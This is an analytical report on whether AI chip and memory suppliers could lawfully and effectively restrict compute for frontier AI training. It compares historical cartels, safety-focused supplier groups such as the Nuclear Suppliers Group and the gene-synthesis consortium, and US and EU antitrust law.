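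Producers kept smuggling "hot oil", pumped in excess of their quotas, to refineries and other states. Congress authorised a ban on interstate shipments of hot oil in 1933, and the price recovered to about $1. The Supreme Court struck down that provision in January 1935, but Congress replaced it the next month with the Connally Hot Oil Act. Federal officials could check the paperwork when oil left the field, so they did not have to watch every well. From 1959 the federal government also limited imports, so foreign oil could not easily replace what Texas held back. The quotas lasted until 1972, when demand had caught up with Texas's capacity and the Commission let producers pump at full rate.

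### Diamonds and potash

De Beers controlled diamond prices for most of the twentieth century with much less help from governments. It usually handled more than 80% of the world's rough diamonds, although its own mines produced much less. It bought the output of other mines through long-term contracts, stored what it could not sell at its chosen price, and offered buyers pre-selected boxes of stones that they could take or leave.

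De Beers could also punish a supplier that left. After Zaire began selling its diamonds independently in 1981, the company released similar low-grade stones from its stockpile. The price fell sharply, and Zaire returned in 1983.

Large new mines in Australia and Canada made it more expensive for De Beers to keep buying up rival supply, and Russia sold more and more diamonds outside its contract with the company. In 1996 the owners of Australia's Argyle mine stopped selling through De Beers. By the end of 1998 De Beers had a stockpile worth nearly $5 billion. It stopped trying to support the whole market in 2000, and its market share later fell to about 40%.

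Nvidia probably could not imitate De Beers by buying its rivals' chips. Google would have little reason to sell the TPUs it needs for Gemini, and Nvidia's money would help the other designers pay for more production.

An agreement in the potash industry involved far fewer companies. From 2005, Uralkali of Russia and Belaruskali of Belarus sold their potash, a fertiliser ingredient, through the Belarusian Potash Company. Together the two producers had about 40% of world exports. A joint sales company makes it difficult for partners to offer secret discounts, because one office negotiates with every customer and tracks each partner's sales.

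Uralkali and Belaruskali sold potash through a joint company, but they could still sell outside it. In December 2012 the president of Belarus cancelled the company's exclusive right to export Belaruskali's potash. Uralkali accused Belaruskali of selling on its own and withdrew in July 2013, saying it would produce as much as it could. Belarus arrested Uralkali's chief executive in Minsk the next month. The price that Chinese importers paid fell from $400 a tonne in early 2013 to $305 a year later, and Uralkali increased its output by about a fifth in 2014. The two firms had known each other's business well for eight years, but neither could stop the other from leaving.

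### The DRAM cartel

Dynamic random-access memory (DRAM) is the working memory in computers and phones, and HBM consists of stacked DRAM chips. As Jackson and Hogg explain, DRAM makers followed common standards, so a computer maker could replace one firm's chips with another's. This left the DRAM makers competing mainly on price and gave them more reason to collude.

According to the European Commission's *Antitrust* (2010), the cartel operated from 1 July 1998 to 15 June 2002. It had ten members: Micron, Samsung, Hynix (now SK Hynix), Infineon, NEC, Hitachi, Mitsubishi, Toshiba, Elpida and Nanya. They shared secret information, mostly in conversations between two companies at a time, and used it to coordinate the prices they offered to large makers of PCs and servers.

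A member of the memory-chip cartel could ask a rival what it planned to charge a customer before making its own offer. Computer makers typically renegotiated chip prices about twice a month, so a firm that undercut the others could expect them to respond sooner than in the compute market, where contracts are large and infrequent.

The DRAM makers fixed prices without production quotas, and each could still build as much capacity as it liked. When computer sales slumped in 2001, memory prices collapsed despite the cartel. Prices rose sharply in early 2002, and large buyers, including the computer makers Dell and Gateway, complained but could not easily buy elsewhere.

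Coordinating ten firms through private conversations was also complicated, because ten firms form 45 possible pairs, compared with three pairs among three firms. Today's memory makers would find it easier to stay in touch because mergers and bankruptcies have removed most of their competitors. Elpida combined the DRAM businesses of NEC and Hitachi, later took over Mitsubishi's, and went bankrupt in 2012. Micron bought it the following year. Infineon's former memory business went bankrupt in 2009.

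### How leniency exposed it

Competition authorities use leniency programmes to turn cartel members against each other. The first company to confess and cooperate can avoid a fine, while later ones get smaller reductions or none.

Suppose a firm expects to earn another $100 million from a cartel, but would have to pay a $300 million fine if another member reported it first. If the probability of that is p, keeping quiet is worth

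100 × (1 − p) − 300 × p = 100 − 400p

in millions of dollars. Reporting first is worth zero, because the extra profits end but the firm pays no fine. The firm should therefore report if it thinks p is more than 25%. Without leniency, a firm that confessed would lose the profits and pay the fine as well, so it would have little reason to come forward.

Micron was the first member of the memory-chip cartel to confess. *Commission issues its first cartel settlement decision in the DRAM case*, by Cleary Gottlieb, the law firm that represented Hynix, traces the American investigation to Micron's application for amnesty. Micron avoided fines and criminal prosecution. Infineon, Hynix, Samsung and Elpida pleaded guilty, and prosecutors secured prison terms for executives at all four. Micron also informed the European Commission in 2002 and received full immunity there.

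| Company | US criminal fine | EU leniency reduction | EU fine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Micron | none | 100% | none |
| Infineon | $160 million | 45% | €56.7 million |
| Hynix | $185 million | 27% | €51.5 million |
| Samsung | $300 million | 18% | €145.7 million |
| Elpida, NEC and Hitachi | $84 million (Elpida) | 18% for Elpida and NEC | €41.3 million in total |
| Toshiba | none | none | €17.6 million |
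| Mitsubishi | none | none | €16.6 million |
| Nanya | none | none | €1.8 million |

The American fines total $729 million and the European ones €331 million. Every company that paid a European fine got a 10% reduction for settling. Without the leniency and settlement reductions, Samsung would have owed about €202 million and Infineon €126 million.

Cleary Gottlieb notes that the Commission made slow progress even though the five largest producers were cooperating. The Commission announced the fines in May 2010, almost eight years after the cartel ended. The delay matters less because Micron's confession had already broken up the cartel. Compute suppliers that secretly agreed on a safety cap would face the same danger, because a member that disliked losing sales could escape the agreement and get its rivals fined by reporting it.

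### New claims about memory prices

Buyers have since made similar accusations against Samsung, SK Hynix and Micron, claiming that the three conspired to restrict DRAM supply between 2016 and 2018. A federal court in California dismissed the case, and an appeals court upheld the dismissal in 2022, according to *Making History*, a publication by Samsung's lawyers at O'Melveny.

On 25 June 2026, 17 consumers and small businesses filed another suit. They allege that the companies began cutting production in late 2022 and then conspired to keep ordinary DRAM scarce, even as its price rose by 697% over 18 months. According to the complaint, the three had more than 91% of global DRAM revenue in the third quarter of 2025 (LitNews, *Judge Refuses to Dismiss DRAM Supply Conspiracy Suit*, 2026). The companies called the suit a "repackaged version" of the one they had already defeated (Law360, *Samsung,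 Other Chipmakers Want Price-Fixing Suit Tossed*).

Judge Noël Wise ruled on 14 November that the buyers' account is plausible enough for the case to proceed. She has not decided whether the companies conspired. The companies must respond to the complaint by 7 December.

The buyers have no direct evidence of an agreement, and rivals may lawfully make the same decision independently. When only three firms sell a product, each can see that the others would probably expand if it did. The buyers therefore have to point to behaviour that would make little sense without an agreement.

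Wise accepted that the companies' shift towards HBM was not enough to show collusion, because HBM was more profitable. She was more persuaded by other steps they allegedly took at the same time. All three signed long-term HBM contracts, while Samsung and SK Hynix reportedly refused such contracts to major buyers of ordinary DRAM. Samsung and Micron delayed or stopped new factories, and Micron announced that it would close its consumer brand, Crucial. All three also decided in the same quarter of 2025 to stop making DDR4, an older but still widely used type of memory.

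In January 2026 Samsung, Micron and SK Hynix allegedly began asking their customers nearly identical questions. TechSpot's *Samsung, Micron, and SK Hynix are accused of conspiring* (2026) reports that the questions covered how customers planned to use the memory. Wise wrote that the similar questions "strongly support a plausible inference of conspiracy". Suppliers trying to limit frontier training would need to ask much the same question about use, so competition authorities could easily mistake their precautions for an ordinary cartel.

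High memory prices could also have an innocent explanation, since AI companies are buying enormous quantities of memory and a DRAM maker can earn more by using its factories to supply them. Wise declined to dismiss the case on that basis, partly because the customer questions began years after the AI boom did.

If the allegations are true, the memory-chip cartel has done nothing to restrain AI, because its members kept ordinary memory scarce while devoting more capacity to the memory that AI accelerators use.

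Jackson and Hogg think the risk of collusion is fairly low in the most advanced parts of AI infrastructure, where technology changes quickly and one firm often leads. They think it is higher where products have matured and a few similar firms compete. HBM, with three makers whose ranking keeps changing, falls somewhere in between.

### The cases compared

The longest-lasting arrangements depended on someone with the power to enforce them. De Beers had the resources to do this itself, while Texas oil producers needed state and federal law. Coffee exporters relied on customs officers in the countries that bought their beans.

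| Case | Members | Enforcement | Outside supply | Duration | Cause of ending |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diamonds | De Beers and the mines that sold through it | Stockpile, contracts and threats to flood the market | Usually under 20%, then growing | About a century, until 2000 | New mines made it too expensive to buy up rival supply |
| Texas oil | Thousands of producers | State quotas and a federal ban on shipping excess oil | Import limits from 1959 | 1935–1972 | Demand caught up with capacity |
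| Tin | More than 20 governments | Export limits and a buffer stock | Brazil, Bolivia and others | 1956–1985 | The buffer stock ran out of money |
| Coffee | About 75 governments, including importers | Importing countries checked certificates | Small, but members also sold cheaply to outside buyers | 1963–1989, with interruptions | Members disagreed about quotas and American support faded |
| Potash | Two companies | Joint sales company | About 60% of exports | 2005–2013 | A dispute over separate sales |
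| Copper | Four governments at first | None beyond members' promises | About two-thirds of production, plus scrap | Export cuts from 1974 to 1976 | Too little market power |
| DRAM | Ten companies | Private exchanges of price information | Small | 1998–2002 | Micron reported the cartel |

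## Have suppliers ever held back for safety rather than profit?

A few groups of sellers have turned customers away because they feared what those customers would do with the product, whereas the sellers of tin, coffee and memory chips wanted higher prices. Governments run most of these groups, but the makers of synthetic DNA set one up themselves.

### The Nuclear Suppliers Group

In May 1974 India tested a nuclear device. The plutonium came from a reactor that Canada had sold India for peaceful purposes, and the United States had supplied heavy water for it. The National Security Archive's *Declassified Documents Show Henry Kissinger's Major Role in the 1974 Initiative* records that Kissinger, then Secretary of State, called American safeguards "lousy" too. His staff offered him either a large public conference or a quiet meeting of the most advanced nuclear exporters, and he chose the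 meeting, probably because it would be easier to manage.

Canada, France, Japan, the Soviet Union, the United Kingdom, the United States and West Germany began meeting in London in 1975. Their club became the Nuclear Suppliers Group (NSG), which now has 48 member governments.

The Nuclear Suppliers Group (NSG) published its first guidelines in 1978. They contain a "trigger list" of reactors, fuel and other specifically nuclear goods, which members should sell only if the buyer accepts inspections by the International Atomic Energy Agency. Since 1992, a buyer without recognised nuclear weapons has had to open all its nuclear facilities to inspectors, including those it built itself. In the same year, the NSG added a second list, of goods such as lasers and machine tools that also have ordinary industrial uses. Iraq had used imports of this kind in a secret weapons programme.

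Members of the Nuclear Suppliers Group (NSG) do not ration nuclear goods. The NSG's own history, reprinted in the NPT Briefing Book's *Export Controls* (2026), says that the group has no mechanism for limiting supply and that each government decides on its own export licences. Governments have refused very few countries that belong to the Non-Proliferation Treaty. At a New York presentation in May, the Nuclear Suppliers Group (2026) listed permitting "the maximum amount of legitimate nuclear and dual-use commerce" among its goals.

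When a member of the Nuclear Suppliers Group refuses an export, it is supposed to tell the others, so that the buyer cannot simply place the same order elsewhere. But the group's guidelines are not legally binding. Russia shipped nuclear fuel to India in January 2001 even though 32 of the 34 members had said this would breach Russia's commitments, according to the Arms Control Association's *The Nuclear Suppliers Group (NSG) at a Glance*.

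The NSG decides by consensus, which should make its rules hard to weaken, but in 2008 the United States got it to relax them for India. President George W. Bush had agreed to cooperate with India on civilian nuclear power, but India had not signed the treaty and would not let inspectors into its weapons facilities. American companies could therefore sell it reactors only if all 45 members at the time agreed to an exemption.

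The talks in Vienna lasted 76 hours. Six countries led calls for nuclear trade with India to end automatically if it tested another weapon, and for a ban on selling it technology for enriching uranium or extracting plutonium. *NSG Waiver for India* (Srivastava, 2008) reports that seven countries were still holding out after the first day, and that the second day's talks ended at 2.30 in the morning. Bush reportedly telephoned China's president, Hu Jintao, and the Chinese delegation stayed away from the last session. The exemption passed on 6 September without the automatic cut-off. The Arms Control Association's *NSG, Congress Approve Nuclear Trade with India* quotes one diplomat as saying that nobody clapped.

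Because the NSG decides by consensus, a single member could now stop it from withdrawing India's exemption, even if India tested a nuclear weapon, though the other members could still end their own trade with India. Under a compute pact with the same rule, Nvidia could press smaller suppliers to approve an exception for one of its customers, then veto any attempt to withdraw it.

### When nuclear sellers manage to act together

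Gheorghe (2019), in *Proliferation and the Logic of the Nuclear Market*, treats the Nuclear Suppliers Group (NSG) as a cartel meant to stop suppliers from competing for buyers by imposing fewer conditions. Without a cartel, a buyer can play suppliers off against each other. For example, a buyer that invites bids from four of ten possible suppliers can choose among 210 different groups of bidders.

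India skilfully played suppliers against each other in the 1950s. It let American officials know what the Soviet Union was offering, and told Western suppliers just enough about its talks with France to worry them. It got better technology on easier terms, and refused to put imported facilities under international inspection. In the late 1960s, the head of the Canadian reactor seller asked, "Are we that desperate?!" because the terms Canada was offering Romania were so generous.

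Gheorghe argues that only great powers can force sellers to stop competing in this way, and that they succeed when their own rivalry is mild or when one of them dominates. The dates when countries acquired nuclear weapons fit this argument. Seven of the ten countries that have built them did so by 1974, while the United States and the Soviet Union were bitter rivals. Two more followed between 1975 and 1990, when the superpowers cooperated in the Nuclear Suppliers Group. From 1991 to 2014, North Korea acquired weapons and South Africa gave its own up, so there was no net increase.

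But ten countries are a small sample, and other things changed at about the same time. For example, the Non-Proliferation Treaty came into force in 1970. According to the NSG's history, the group was inactive from 1978 to 1991, which covers most of the period in which Gheorghe credits it with slowing the spread of weapons. The guidelines stayed in force, so members may have followed them without meeting.

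South Korea's case suggests that direct American pressure was a major reason suppliers held back. In the mid-1970s South Korea wanted reactors from Canada and a plant from France to extract plutonium from used fuel. The United States persuaded France to withdraw in return for compensation. Canada threatened to withhold its reactors, and the United States threatened to stop financing the reactors that American firms had already sold to South Korea. South Korea began to back down in January 1976, the month the Nuclear Suppliers Group adopted its guidelines.

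Sellers outside the Nuclear Suppliers Group (NSG) have seriously undermined it. North Korea and Iran both obtained enrichment technology from Pakistan, which has never been a member. Gheorghe expects the NSG to weaken as rivalry grows between the United States, China and Russia, and points out that China already supplies Pakistan with nuclear technology despite the group's rules. An agreement on compute that needed China's cooperation would face the same rivalry.

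### CoCom and the quiet submarines

From 1949 to 1994 the United States and its allies restricted sales to the Soviet bloc through the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls, or CoCom. *Multilateral Export Control Policy* (1979), a chapter by the US Office of Technology Assessment, describes CoCom as an informal organisation. Its members kept three lists, covering arms, nuclear goods and industrial goods with military uses, and each member enforced the lists under its own laws. A government that wanted to sell a listed item had to ask the other members for an exception, and any of them could object. Computers were important enough that the Office counted their exceptions separately.

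The embargo cost Western Europe more than the United States, because Western Europe had long traded with the East and the United States sold it very little. Under a 1951 law, the United States could cut off aid to countries that shipped strategic goods to the Soviet bloc, but this threat weakened as the aid declined. The allies won large cuts to the list of embargoed goods in 1954 and 1958. In 1957 Britain announced that it would no longer treat China more strictly than the Soviet Union, and most of the other members soon did the same.

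The best-known breach involved companies in two member countries. In the early 1980s a small Japanese trading firm approached Toshiba Machine, a Toshiba subsidiary, on behalf of a Soviet buyer. Toshiba Machine agreed to supply large milling machines that could shape submarine propellers very precisely. The trading house C. Itoh brokered the deal, and Kongsberg, a Norwegian state-owned arms maker, provided the computers and software, according to King's College London's *The Toshiba Kongsberg case*. The export application described a simpler machine that CoCom did not restrict.

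A smoother propeller makes a submarine quieter and harder to track. Western officials blamed the sale for quieter Soviet submarines, though the Soviet navy had begun quieting them before the machines arrived.

Accounts differ on how the deal came to light. In one, an employee of the trading firm tried to blackmail his colleagues and Toshiba Machine, then reported the sale to CoCom. There were other such sales. The Los Angeles Times' *Foreign Sales of Technology to Soviets Told* reported in 1987 that Norwegian police had found that a Kongsberg subsidiary sold the Soviet Union 140 computerised milling devices through other countries between 1974 and 1984.

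A Japanese court fined Toshiba Machine 2 million yen, about $15,000 at the time, for its part in a deal worth about $17 million. The American response did more damage. Toshiba's chairman and president resigned in 1987 as Congress debated sanctions, and the following year the United States banned imports from Toshiba Machine and Kongsberg's trading company for three years. CoCom could not have imposed an import ban itself, and neither could a private compute pact whose members broke the agreement.

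### DNA makers screen their own customers

Companies that make synthetic DNA let researchers order a genetic sequence online and receive it by post. In 2006 journalists at the Guardian ordered a short, harmless piece of smallpox DNA and had it delivered to a home address. People feared that someone could buy enough pieces to assemble a virus.

In 2009 gene synthesis companies disagreed about how carefully to check orders. Two large producers, DNA2.0 and Geneart, favoured a cheap, mostly automatic check against a list of dangerous genes. A group of mainly German firms wanted human experts to examine suspicious orders. The cheaper proposal drew heavy criticism. That November DNA2.0, Geneart and three other companies founded the International Gene Synthesis Consortium (IGSC), whose protocol included expert review. In this case competition over standards led to a stricter one, perhaps because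 the large drug companies that buy DNA did not want a careless supplier.

IGSC members compare each ordered sequence, and the proteins it could produce, with a database of dangerous pathogens and toxins. They also check who the customer is. If a sequence matches, an expert looks at it and asks what the customer needs it for. The member can then refuse the order or contact the authorities. Members keep records for at least eight years. They still compete on price and can sell as much DNA as they like.

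The IGSC has long said its members have about 80% of the world's commercial gene-synthesis capacity. Some companies outside it also screen orders, but many countries do not require them to, and a company that skips the checks can deliver sooner and charge less. Screening also becomes a larger share of the cost of each order as DNA gets cheaper. The IGSC can exclude a member that breaks the protocol, but it has no power over a company that never joined.

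The checks can also fail. In an FBI-approved test, Rey Edison, Shay Toner and Kevin Esvelt of MIT ordered lightly disguised fragments of the 1918 influenza virus from 38 suppliers, and 36 of them sent the DNA. In 2025 researchers led by Microsoft reported that they had used AI to design more than 70,000 variants of 72 dangerous proteins. Some screening programs missed many of the variants. Software makers then updated their programs, which still missed about 3% of the variants most likely to work.

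Governments have slowly begun to make the voluntary checks mandatory. An American framework issued in 2024 required researchers with federal funding to buy only from suppliers that screen. It was also due to lower the minimum length for screening from 200 nucleotides (the units of DNA) to 50 in October 2026, because buyers can join short pieces together. In May 2025 President Trump ordered officials to revise or replace the framework within 90 days, but they missed the deadline. In December 2025 the European Commission proposed a Biotech Act that would make screening compulsory in the EU. Early in 2026 Senators Tom Cotton and Amy Klobuchar introduced a bill that would direct the US Commerce Department to write binding rules.

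The IGSC is the closest private parallel to a pact among compute suppliers, and it shows that competitors will pay for some precautions without a law requiring them. But its members did not have to decide for themselves what was dangerous, since their database draws on official lists of pathogens. Compute suppliers would have to agree among themselves on which training runs to refuse. A DNA maker also loses very little by turning down an occasional suspicious order, while a compute supplier could lose much more by refusing a frontier laboratory, since these laboratories are among the biggest users of accelerators.

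### Leaving fossil fuels in the ground

In climate policy, total output does matter, because a barrel of oil does much the same damage whoever burns it. Most climate agreements try to reduce demand, but if some countries burn less oil, its price falls and others burn more. If some countries cut production instead, the price rises and other producers pump more. In both cases, the increase elsewhere offsets part of the cut.

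In *Buy Coal!* (2012), Bård Harstad proposed a way round this. A coalition of countries that care about the climate would buy foreign deposits that are barely worth extracting, and leave them alone. Suppose oil sells for $60 a barrel and a foreign deposit costs $55 a barrel to extract, so its owner would earn $5 a barrel. If the coalition values the avoided climate damage at $20 a barrel, it can pay the owner $6 a barrel and both sides gain.

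The coalition would also buy deposits that cost a little more than $60 to extract, since these would come into production if the price rose. It could then cut its own output and let the price rise a few dollars without causing anyone else to pump more. In Harstad's model, this removes the leakage entirely, and the outcome is as efficient as if every country had joined.

The closest real attempt failed. In 2007 Ecuador offered to leave the oil under part of Yasuní National Park in the ground if other countries paid it $3.6 billion, about half of what the oil was worth. Each donor could hope that others would pay, and Ecuador had received only about $13 million by 2013, when it gave up the plan. In 2023 Ecuadorians voted to stop the drilling.

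Buying out potential competitors would work even less well for compute than for oil, because oil deposits are limited while companies can always build another chip factory. If Nvidia and its rivals paid Intel not to make accelerators, the payment would encourage other companies to threaten to make them.

*The case for a supply-side climate treaty* (Asheim et al., 2019) argues that producers might willingly join a treaty limiting extraction, because consumers would bear much of the cost through higher prices. If the elasticity of demand is 0.5 and all oil producers cut output by 10%, the price rises by about 23% and their revenue by 11%. They also save the cost of extracting the oil they no longer produce. The higher price gives countries outside the treaty a reason to burn less and invest in alternatives.

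The treaty would not need every producer. With the elasticities Smith used for oil, a group with 60% of world production would face an elasticity of demand for its output of about 1.03. A small cut would barely change its revenue and would reduce its costs, so it would still gain. A group with 40% would face an elasticity of 1.7, so a cut would reduce its revenue.

As in the four-firm example, the profit incentive supports only limited cuts. A modest cut in oil production can please both oil ministers and environmentalists, but stopping climate change eventually requires far deeper cuts than producers would choose for profit. So far, the governments most willing to limit production have had little to lose. Denmark and Costa Rica launched the Beyond Oil and Gas Alliance in 2021, but Denmark is a small producer and Costa Rica produces no oil.

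### One careless seller can be enough

Except for the climate proposals, these schemes restrict only particular customers and uses. Members can otherwise sell freely, so joining costs them much less than joining a cartel that cuts everyone's output. But they also don't get the higher prices that usually reward cartel members. A DNA maker that refuses a suspicious customer does not earn more from its other customers, so its reasons for refusing have to be conscience, reputation or the law.

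Cheating is also more dangerous than in a profit cartel. A determined buyer of dangerous DNA needs only one company to make a mistake. If each of n sellers independently refuses a dangerous order with probability q, the chance that at least one accepts it is

1 − qⁿ

The small number of compute suppliers makes restraint easier. If each seller refused 95% of the time, a buyer who tried 38 sellers would have an 86% chance of success, but one who could try only three would have a 14% chance. Belfield notes that each of the dual-use goods on the NSG's list has between 6 and 59 manufacturers worldwide, while many steps in the AI supply chain have only one to three. At the same refusal rate, a buyer would have a 26% chance with six manufacturers and a 95% chance with 59.

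The formula assumes that sellers make unrelated mistakes and do not warn each other. The NSG's practice of sharing refusals would lower the buyer's chances. Compute suppliers could share refusals too, and they would be less likely to miss a dangerous order by accident because frontier laboratories are conspicuous. They would be much more likely to accept the order deliberately, because it could be worth billions of dollars.

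## Would competition law allow it?

Nobody seems to have brought an antitrust case against the gene synthesis companies over their screening rules, which do not limit sales. Compute suppliers would be agreeing to sell less, or to turn away some of their biggest customers, and competition law treats such agreements much more harshly.

### The American rules

American law matters most, because the leading laboratories outside China are nearly all American. It also covers foreign suppliers whose agreements affect American buyers, as in the DRAM case against Samsung and Hynix. Section 1 of the Sherman Act of 1890 prohibits every contract or conspiracy "in restraint of trade". Taken literally, that would rule out most business contracts, so since 1911 the Supreme Court has read it to cover only unreasonable restraints. A plaintiff has to prove that separate firms made an agreement and that the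 agreement was unreasonable.

Courts judge most agreements under the rule of reason. The plaintiff must show that the agreement harmed competition, for example by raising prices. The firms can answer that it also helps competition, perhaps by making a better product possible. If they succeed, the plaintiff can still win by showing that a less restrictive agreement would have achieved the same benefit.

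The per se rule is much stricter. Once a plaintiff proves that competitors fixed prices, rigged bids, divided customers or limited output, the court condemns the agreement without asking whether it did any good. Courts do this because, as the Supreme Court put it in a 1984 case about televised college football, "the probability that these practices are anticompetitive is so high" (quoted in Felstead, 2026, *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*). The Court nevertheless used the rule of reason in that case, because a sports league cannot exist unless its teams agree on some rules. Nvidia and Google can sell accelerators without agreeing on anything, so that exception would not help them.

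A company that breaks Section 1 can face a criminal fine of up to $100 million, or twice the gain or loss from the offence if that is more. Executives can go to prison for up to ten years. Customers can sue for three times what the agreement cost them, and each cartel member is liable for the whole sum.

### A joint cap on output

If Samsung, SK Hynix and Micron agreed to halve their shipments of high-bandwidth memory, a court would almost certainly apply the per se rule, whatever their reasons. In a similar case, a federal judge in New Mexico has let the core of a proposed class action proceed against Hess, Pioneer, Continental and other oil companies, which allegedly conspired to slow shale production, according to Law360's *Hess, Pioneer, Others Can't Duck Shale Oil Price-Fix Claims*.

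Damages are a bigger threat to a safety cap than to an ordinary cartel. In the four-firm example, competing firms charge 36. A safety cap of 20 units raises the price to 80, so customers overpay by 44 × 20 = 880 a year and can claim 2,640. The cap brings the four firms only 176 more profit than competition would. They would therefore lose money if the chance of having to pay was above

176/2,640 ≈ 7%

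For the ordinary cartel of 40 units, the same calculation gives 576/2,880, or 20%. Suppliers who cared about safety might accept an expected loss, but one member could have to pay the entire bill of 2,640, almost nine times its yearly profit under the cap.

### A joint refusal to supply the largest runs

Suppliers could instead keep selling as many chips as before and refuse only customers who plan training runs above an agreed size. Lawyers call this a group boycott, and the Supreme Court has been hostile to boycotts by private groups that set themselves up as regulators.

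In *Fashion Originators' Guild* (1941), dress makers who were losing sales to cheap copies refused to supply shops that stocked them. The Guild sent shoppers to inspect stores, audited its members' books and fined any member that sold to a blacklisted shop. It argued that copying was wrong and harmed the industry, but the Court held that this was no defence, even if copying was illegal under state law. The Court also objected that the Guild had become an "extra-governmental agency" with its own tribunals. A compute pact with auditors, a no-sale list and deposits that members forfeit if they cheat would closely resemble the Guild's scheme.

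*Radiant Burners* (1961) involved safety more directly. The American Gas Association tested gas appliances, and utilities allegedly refused to supply gas for any burner without the association's seal of approval. The maker of a rejected burner said the tests were arbitrary and its competitors helped run them. The Court ruled that the alleged conduct, if proven, would violate Section 1.

The Court softened its approach in *Northwest Wholesale Stationers* (1985). A purchasing cooperative of about 100 office-supply shops had expelled a member without a hearing. The Court refused to treat this as automatically (per se) illegal, because such cooperatives help small shops buy cheaply and nobody had shown that this one had market power. It kept the per se rule mainly for boycotts in which powerful firms deny competitors something they need.

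Under that test, much depends on who joins the pact. If Google joined, it would be helping deny compute to OpenAI, whose models compete with Gemini. The three memory makers don't compete with any frontier laboratory, so a court would be more likely to judge them under the rule of reason. But they control nearly all the supply of memory, which every laboratory needs.

Good intentions did not help the lawyers in *Superior Court Trial Lawyers* (1990). About 100 lawyers whom the city of Washington paid to defend poor people refused to take new cases until it raised their pay. City officials sympathised, since the low rates were bad for the lawyers' clients too, and soon gave in. The Court nevertheless applied the per se rule. It compared per se rules to speed limits, which a driver breaks even if nobody gets hurt. Compute suppliers could reply that they would be asking laboratories for safer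 behaviour, whereas the lawyers wanted more money. That difference might persuade a court to apply the rule of reason, but it would not win the suppliers the case.

### How far can a safety defence go?

Even under the rule of reason, a court may refuse to consider whether a restraint saves lives. In *Professional Engineers* (1978), a professional society's code of ethics barred engineers from discussing prices with a client until the client had chosen an engineer. The society argued that price competition would lead to cheap and dangerous buildings. The Supreme Court called this argument a "frontal assault on the basic policy of the Sherman Act". It held that the rule of reason concerns effects on competition, so defendants cannot argue that competition itself is too dangerous.

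Suppliers could try to present safety as a matter of quality. Courts often accept private safety standards because they help customers compare products and buy with confidence. For example, cloud companies might value an accelerator with a tamper-resistant meter that records how much computation it has done. An agreement on how such meters should work would be fairly easy to defend, but a cap on sales would be harder to defend because it wouldn't improve the chips.

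Felstead thinks a court might be more lenient towards AI because the risks are catastrophic and fall largely on people who are neither buyers nor sellers. But the second reason also makes it harder to describe safety as something customers are paying for.

Lower courts have occasionally been more generous. In 1993 an appeals court reviewed an agreement between MIT and the Ivy League universities to offer students the same financial aid. It told the trial judge to consider that the agreement might open these universities to more poor students. But in 2021, when the association that runs American college sports asked for lenient treatment because of its social aims, the Supreme Court refused and said that such arguments belonged in Congress.

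### Separate contracts with a common auditor

Felstead examines a scheme by Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett for pausing AI development. When a model fails a test for dangerous capabilities, its developer stops work on it, other developers pause work on similar models, and everyone resumes once the danger is under control. The developers could agree on this directly, or each could sign its own contract with a shared auditor that runs the tests. Felstead considers separate contracts more defensible, but notes that one firm's failed test would still suppress another firm's output.

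Suppliers could copy the design. Samsung, SK Hynix and Micron would each promise an auditor to sell memory only for accelerators going to approved laboratories, without promising one another anything. Courts know this structure as a hub-and-spoke conspiracy. In the 1990s the retailer Toys "R" Us persuaded toy makers, one by one, to keep their most popular toys out of discount warehouse clubs. Each toy maker was reluctant to give up those sales while its rivals kept selling to the clubs, so Toys "R" Us passed assurances between them. In 2000 an appeals court upheld the Federal Trade Commission's finding that the toy makers had in effect agreed with each other.

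The main legal question for a compute pact would be whether Micron would have signed if Samsung had not. If the contracts took effect only once all three firms had signed, a court could easily infer an agreement among them. The suppliers would run less legal risk if the auditor published its verdict on each laboratory, kept every supplier's sales figures secret and let each supplier decide whom to serve. But then Micron would have no assurance that Samsung was limiting its sales too.

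### A supplier acting alone

A supplier that acts alone has much more freedom. Colgate refused to sell soap to shops that undercut its suggested prices, and in *Colgate* (1919) the Supreme Court held that a manufacturer with no purpose of creating a monopoly may choose its customers. Nvidia could therefore announce that it will not supply laboratories that train models above, say, 10^27 FLOP, and then stop selling to any that do. If AMD independently did the same, there would still be no agreement, but there would be a legal risk if either company asked the other for assurances.

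Section 2 of the Sherman Act limits what a monopolist may do alone. American courts have often found monopoly power in firms with more than about 70% of a market and doubted it near 60%, so whether Nvidia counts as a monopolist depends on whether its share is closer to 60% or 86%. But Section 2 mainly protects a monopolist's competitors. In *Lorain Journal* (1951), a newspaper broke the law by refusing advertisements from businesses that also advertised on a local radio station. Nvidia could not refuse to supply a laboratory for also buying TPUs, but it could probably refuse one for failing a safety test.

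Google would face more suspicion if it cut off Anthropic, which is both a customer and a competitor. In *Aspen Skiing* (1985), the Court ruled against a company that owned three ski areas and had ended a profitable joint ticket with its only rival in town. Anthropic could not easily rely on that case because Google's share of the accelerator market is too small, and in 2004 the Court described *Aspen Skiing* as close to the limit of Section 2. TSMC has a much larger share but does not compete with its customers.

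### Europe and East Asia

Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union prohibits agreements that restrict competition, explicitly including those that limit production or technical development. The European Commission can fine a company up to 10% of its worldwide annual revenue. For Nvidia, the maximum would be about $42 billion, based on its expected revenue for this fiscal year.

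Article 101 also allows an agreement that meets four conditions:

- It improves production or promotes technical or economic progress.
- Consumers get a fair share of the benefit.
- Every restriction in it is indispensable.
- It leaves substantial competition in the market.

In 2000 the Commission used this exception to approve an agreement among washing machine makers to stop producing their least efficient models. It counted the benefit to the environment, which it estimated at more than seven times the extra cost of the more efficient machines.

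EU law exempts some restrictive agreements that benefit consumers, but American law has no clear equivalent. A safety pact could argue that everyone, including the suppliers' customers, benefits from avoiding a catastrophe. The suppliers would still have to prove that only a joint limit could achieve this, and a cap covering almost the whole market might fail the exemption's last condition, that the agreement not allow them to eliminate competition. In 2021 the European Commission fined BMW and Volkswagen €875 million for agreeing with Daimler not to clean diesel exhaust better than the law required. Daimler escaped a fine by reporting the cartel. The carmakers had held back a safer technology, the opposite of what a compute pact would intend, but the case shows that the Commission will punish competitors for slowing technical progress together.

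Article 102 prohibits a dominant company from abusing its position, even if it acts alone. The nail-gun maker Hilti argued that it had refused some sales because rival companies' nails were unsafe in its tools. In 1991 an EU court ruled that public authorities enforce safety laws and that a dominant company should not remove supposedly dangerous products on its own initiative. Hilti also sold nails, so it had an obvious reason to exaggerate the danger. Nvidia's investments in some laboratories could raise similar doubts about a safety justification for refusing sales.

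| Arrangement | United States | European Union |
|---|---|---|
| Joint cap on output | Almost certainly illegal per se | Illegal unless it meets all four conditions |
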